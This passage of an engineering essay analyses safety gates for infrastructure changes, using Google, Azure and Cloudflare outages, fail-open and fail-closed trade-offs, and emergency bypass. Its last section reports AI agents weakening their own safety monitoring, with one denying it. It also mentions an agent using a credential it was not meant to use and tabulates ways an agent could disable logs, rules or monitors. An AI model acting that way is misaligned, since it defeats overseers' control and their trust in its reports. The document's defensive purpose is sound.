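Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had built an off switch for the new check in advance. The switch was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and active everywhere after 40. In some large regions, though, the restarting copies of Service Control overloaded their shared database, and the worst-hit region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover. Customers waited about an hour for the first public notice because the outage had also taken down Google's status service.

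Google promised to distribute global data in stages, put changes to critical programs behind feature flags, and redesign Service Control so that requests can still go through when one of its checks fails.

### A health gate that measured too early

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service that receives internet traffic at more than 200 sites and passes it to customers' applications, failed worldwide on 29 October 2025. Microsoft first blamed a software defect that let a configuration change "bypass safety validations" (quoted in InfoQ, 2025, and The Stack).

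Microsoft later gave a different account. According to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025), the change went through the staged rollout and passed every health check. Each server loaded the new configuration and reported success before clearing the old one from memory. The crash happened during that clearing, after the gate had let the change through.

The completed rollout had also updated the "last known good" copy, which the system keeps for rollbacks, so that copy contained the fault too. Restarting the crashed software meant reloading hundreds of thousands of configurations, which took about four and a half hours.

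The later account is more convincing because it identifies the step that failed. Microsoft could have simply closed the gap if the change had skipped the gate, but the change passed, so Microsoft had to alter what the gate measures. Servers now finish all the processing before they report success, which should reveal this type of fault within ten seconds at each stage.

Microsoft also lengthened the rollout from 5–10 minutes to about 45. It planned to give each server a separate process, the Food Taster, that loads every new configuration first and serves no customers. If the Food Taster crashes, the rest of the server keeps using the old configuration.

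### A fast path without stages

Cloudflare runs a network that delivers and protects other companies' websites. In 2025 it released software in stages, with automatic rollback, but it could send configuration to its whole network within seconds. Sending configuration this way contributed to two outages in less than three weeks.

The first, on 18 November, began when a change to a database's permissions caused duplicate entries in a file that helps Cloudflare recognise automated visitors. The file normally had about 60 entries. The duplicates pushed it past the software's limit of 200, and the software crashed instead of rejecting the file.

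Engineers were making the database permission change gradually, but this gave little protection because the file it affected went to every server at once (Cloudflare, 2025). A new version of the file came out every five minutes, good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours.

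On 5 December, Cloudflare was gradually enlarging a memory buffer to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the new size, so engineers turned it off through the fast path. They followed the standard procedure for using a killswitch, a control that disables faulty rules. But nobody had used the killswitch on this type of rule before, and it triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025).

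Cloudflare had started to fix the fast path after the November outage but hadn't finished. In May 2026 it announced that most internal configuration changes now roll out gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback. It also wrote down its engineering rules and has AI reviewers flag code that may break them. Cloudflare says these rules would have stopped both outages, which is probably true because they forbid the coding mistakes behind them. This is weaker evidence that the rules will prevent the next outage, which may come from a mistake that no rule covers.

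### Failing open or failing closed

When a check breaks, it can fail open and let everything through, or fail closed and stop everything. The better choice depends on what is waiting to pass. Suppose a share *h* of the items is harmful, each harmful item costs *D*, and stopping an item costs *c*. On average, failing open is cheaper if

h × D < c

In one invented example, one request in 1,000 exceeds its quota, at a cost of $1, and refusing a request costs 5 cents. Failing open then costs an average of 0.1 cents per request, compared with 5 cents for failing closed. In a second invented example, one infrastructure change in 50 is harmful and costs $50,000, while delaying a change costs $200. Failing open then costs an average of $1,000 per change, five times as much as failing closed.

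The outages fit this pattern. Google's quota check did more harm by failing closed than it would have by failing open, because it blocked a great many legitimate requests to enforce a limit that few would have exceeded. At Facebook, a bug made the audit tool fail open, which had the same effect as having no tool and did far more harm than delaying a maintenance command would have.

Failing closed can cause long outages even when it is the right choice. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes two failures on 8 December 2025 in the system that authorises customers to create and manage cloud resources. An automatic process replaced an access key that engineers had meant to replace by hand, and the system could no longer read its own authorisation policies. Management operations failed for about three hours in Azure's cloud for the US government and for about nine hours in its separate cloud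 in China. Failing open could have been much worse, because the system would have accepted requests without checking whether the sender was allowed to make them.

One program may therefore need to fail open for some checks and closed for others. A quota check can usually fail open, but an authorisation check shouldn't. Google's plan to separate Service Control's functions would make this possible, though its report doesn't say which checks would still fail closed.

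The default value a check returns when it fails matters too. During the November outage, Cloudflare's older software kept running and gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots then blocked real people.

A third option, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale", is to reject the new configuration and keep using the last one that worked. The system fails open or closed only if that copy is missing. A policy engine could likewise keep using its previous rules, but it would then not enforce any prohibition added since. The Azure outage shows that a configuration should run for some time before the system relies on it as the fallback. Microsoft has since moved some of its own critical services to a separate set of servers that runs on day-old configuration.

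The formula also assumes that the check broke for reasons unrelated to the change. If an agent submits a malformed plan that crashes the policy engine, failing open lets that plan through. A gate on agents' changes should therefore normally fail closed when it has no usable older rules to fall back on.

### Emergency bypass

A gate that fails closed can block its own repair, so operators need a way past it. Many call this "break glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. At Cloudflare, it lets certain people raise their own privileges to deal with a serious incident.

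In both of its 2025 outages, Cloudflare's security systems kept staff from tools they needed for the repair, and some internal systems had failed along with the network. Cloudflare has since built backup access routes for 18 important services, and over 200 staff practised using them in April 2026. Bypassing failing software can also limit the damage before anyone finds the cause. On 18 November 2025, engineers routed two services around the failing software nearly an hour and a half before the main fix.

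Engineers can easily end up using such tools for ordinary work. On 9 October 2025, nearly three weeks before the worldwide failure, a change to Azure Front Door did skip its gate. A defect had produced data that some servers couldn't process, and the protection system blocked it. Engineers later cleaned up the stuck data by hand, which overrode the block. The data spread and reduced availability, mainly in Europe (about 6%) and Africa (about 16%). Cloudflare's killswitch was also a tool for incidents, but on 5 December engineers used it to turn off a testing tool they didn't need at the time.

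A bypass seems safe because it usually causes no harm. If 2% of changes are harmful, a team that skips the gate for 20 ordinary changes has a 67% chance of seeing no harm (0.98²⁰). The risk is much higher for changes that a check has blocked. In the earlier example of a twin test, 18 of the 67 blocked changes were harmful, so overriding five such blocks would have about a 79% chance of letting through at least one harmful change. An emergency procedure should therefore treat a broken check differently from a working check that has blocked a change.

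An organisation can limit the bypass in several ways:

- A named person opens it for a stated incident. An agent can ask for it but can't open it.
- The credentials cover only the systems involved and expire after a short time.
- The change still goes to a small part of production first, even if only for a minute or two.
- Someone outside the team gets an alert immediately, and a log outside the affected system records every command.
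- Afterwards, someone runs the skipped checks on the change.

Microsoft's stricter remedy is to keep its protection system for Front Door configuration on at all times and to put even internal clean-up work through the same stages. This is compatible with Cloudflare's approach, because staff can have emergency access to their tools and still send changes through a staged rollout.

Releasing changes in stages also slows repairs, though. On 5 December, the path that spread Cloudflare's faulty change within seconds also spread the correction in about a minute. A reasonable compromise is to let rollbacks to a proven version move faster than new changes. An organisation should also count how often people bypass the gate. If they do it every week, the gate is probably too slow or rejects too many good changes, and stricter emergency rules won't fix that.

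### When an agent can alter its own checks

The operators' checks failed by accident, but an agent with enough access can also change the rules, twin, logs or monitors that apply to it. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while working, and that one had then denied doing so. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that the incidents occurred during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't consider them its most severe.

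An ordinary task can create this problem. The shop's operators told their agent to cut the database's costs, and storing a log of every connection costs money. Turning the log off would follow the instruction, but it would also remove the record that showed the accounting server trying to reach the replica.

The most direct protection is to give the checks different owners and credentials from the systems they govern. If the agent's login can't change the log settings, it makes no difference how the agent reads its instructions. The shop could divide the work as follows:

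| Check | How an agent might weaken it | Separation | Regular test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Add an exception for its own change | Only the security team can publish rules | Submit a plan that opens port 5432 to the internet |
| Twin | Leave busy periods out of the replayed traffic | The agent can submit changes and read results, but not choose the traffic | Submit a connection limit of 300 |
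| Logs | Turn off logging to save money | Logs go to an account that the agent can't write to or configure | Make a harmless change outside the pipeline and see whether anyone notices |
| Monitors | Raise the number of failures that triggers a rollback | The operations team sets the limits | Cause artificial failures in a canary and see whether it rolls back |

#### A gate for changes to the rules

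The people who own the rules can also make mistakes, so changes to the rules need their own gate. That gate has to evaluate each proposed change under the rules already in force. Otherwise, a single change could remove the rule against deleting databases and delete a database. The simplest safeguard is to reject any plan that alters both a check and the infrastructure it protects.

The solver can check whether a new version of a set of Cedar rules allows anything that the old one refused. If it does, someone from the team that owns the rules has to approve the change. The new rules can then run in log-only mode, and after that in one pipeline before the others. New prohibitions should go through these stages too, even though they only make the rules stricter. A mistaken prohibition can stop all work, and Google's outage shows that a policy engine can crash on a badly formed policy, whatever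 the policy is for. An urgent rule can go through all the stages in minutes.

#### Testing with changes known to be bad

A broken check may go unnoticed for a long time, because a check that has stopped refusing bad changes looks the same as one that hasn't received any. Regularly submitting known bad changes shows whether the check still works. These tests should target a decoy, such as an empty, unused database, in case the check lets a bad change through. They should also use the same route as real changes, since a separate test route may work when the real one doesn't.

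If a check has stopped working entirely, a daily test finds the fault within a day. But if it misses a random 10% of one kind of bad change, twenty tests with that kind of change have an 88% chance of catching at least one miss (1 − 0.9²⁰).

That calculation doesn't apply to a fault that the tests can't trigger. CrowdStrike could have run its 12 test cases every day for years without finding the missing input. Randomly generated tests help find such faults, and both CrowdStrike and Microsoft turned to them after their outages. Microsoft wants them to produce invalid combinations that its usual test cases might never reach.

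#### What separation can't ensure

Separate owners may be less independent than they look. If the security team writes its rules with the same model that the operations team uses to propose changes, one misunderstanding can affect both the rules and the changes. An agent without access to the rules can still ask for a looser one and give a reasonable explanation, and a busy owner may agree. Separate accounts at one cloud provider depend on the same authorisation system, which can fail for all of them at once, as Azure's did.

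Separation also works only while the credentials stay separate. The PocketOS agent wasn't meant to use the token it found, but the token worked. Every organisation has a few credentials that can change all the checks at once. Their owners can keep them offline and require two people to use them, but anyone or anything that obtains them can switch off the other checks.
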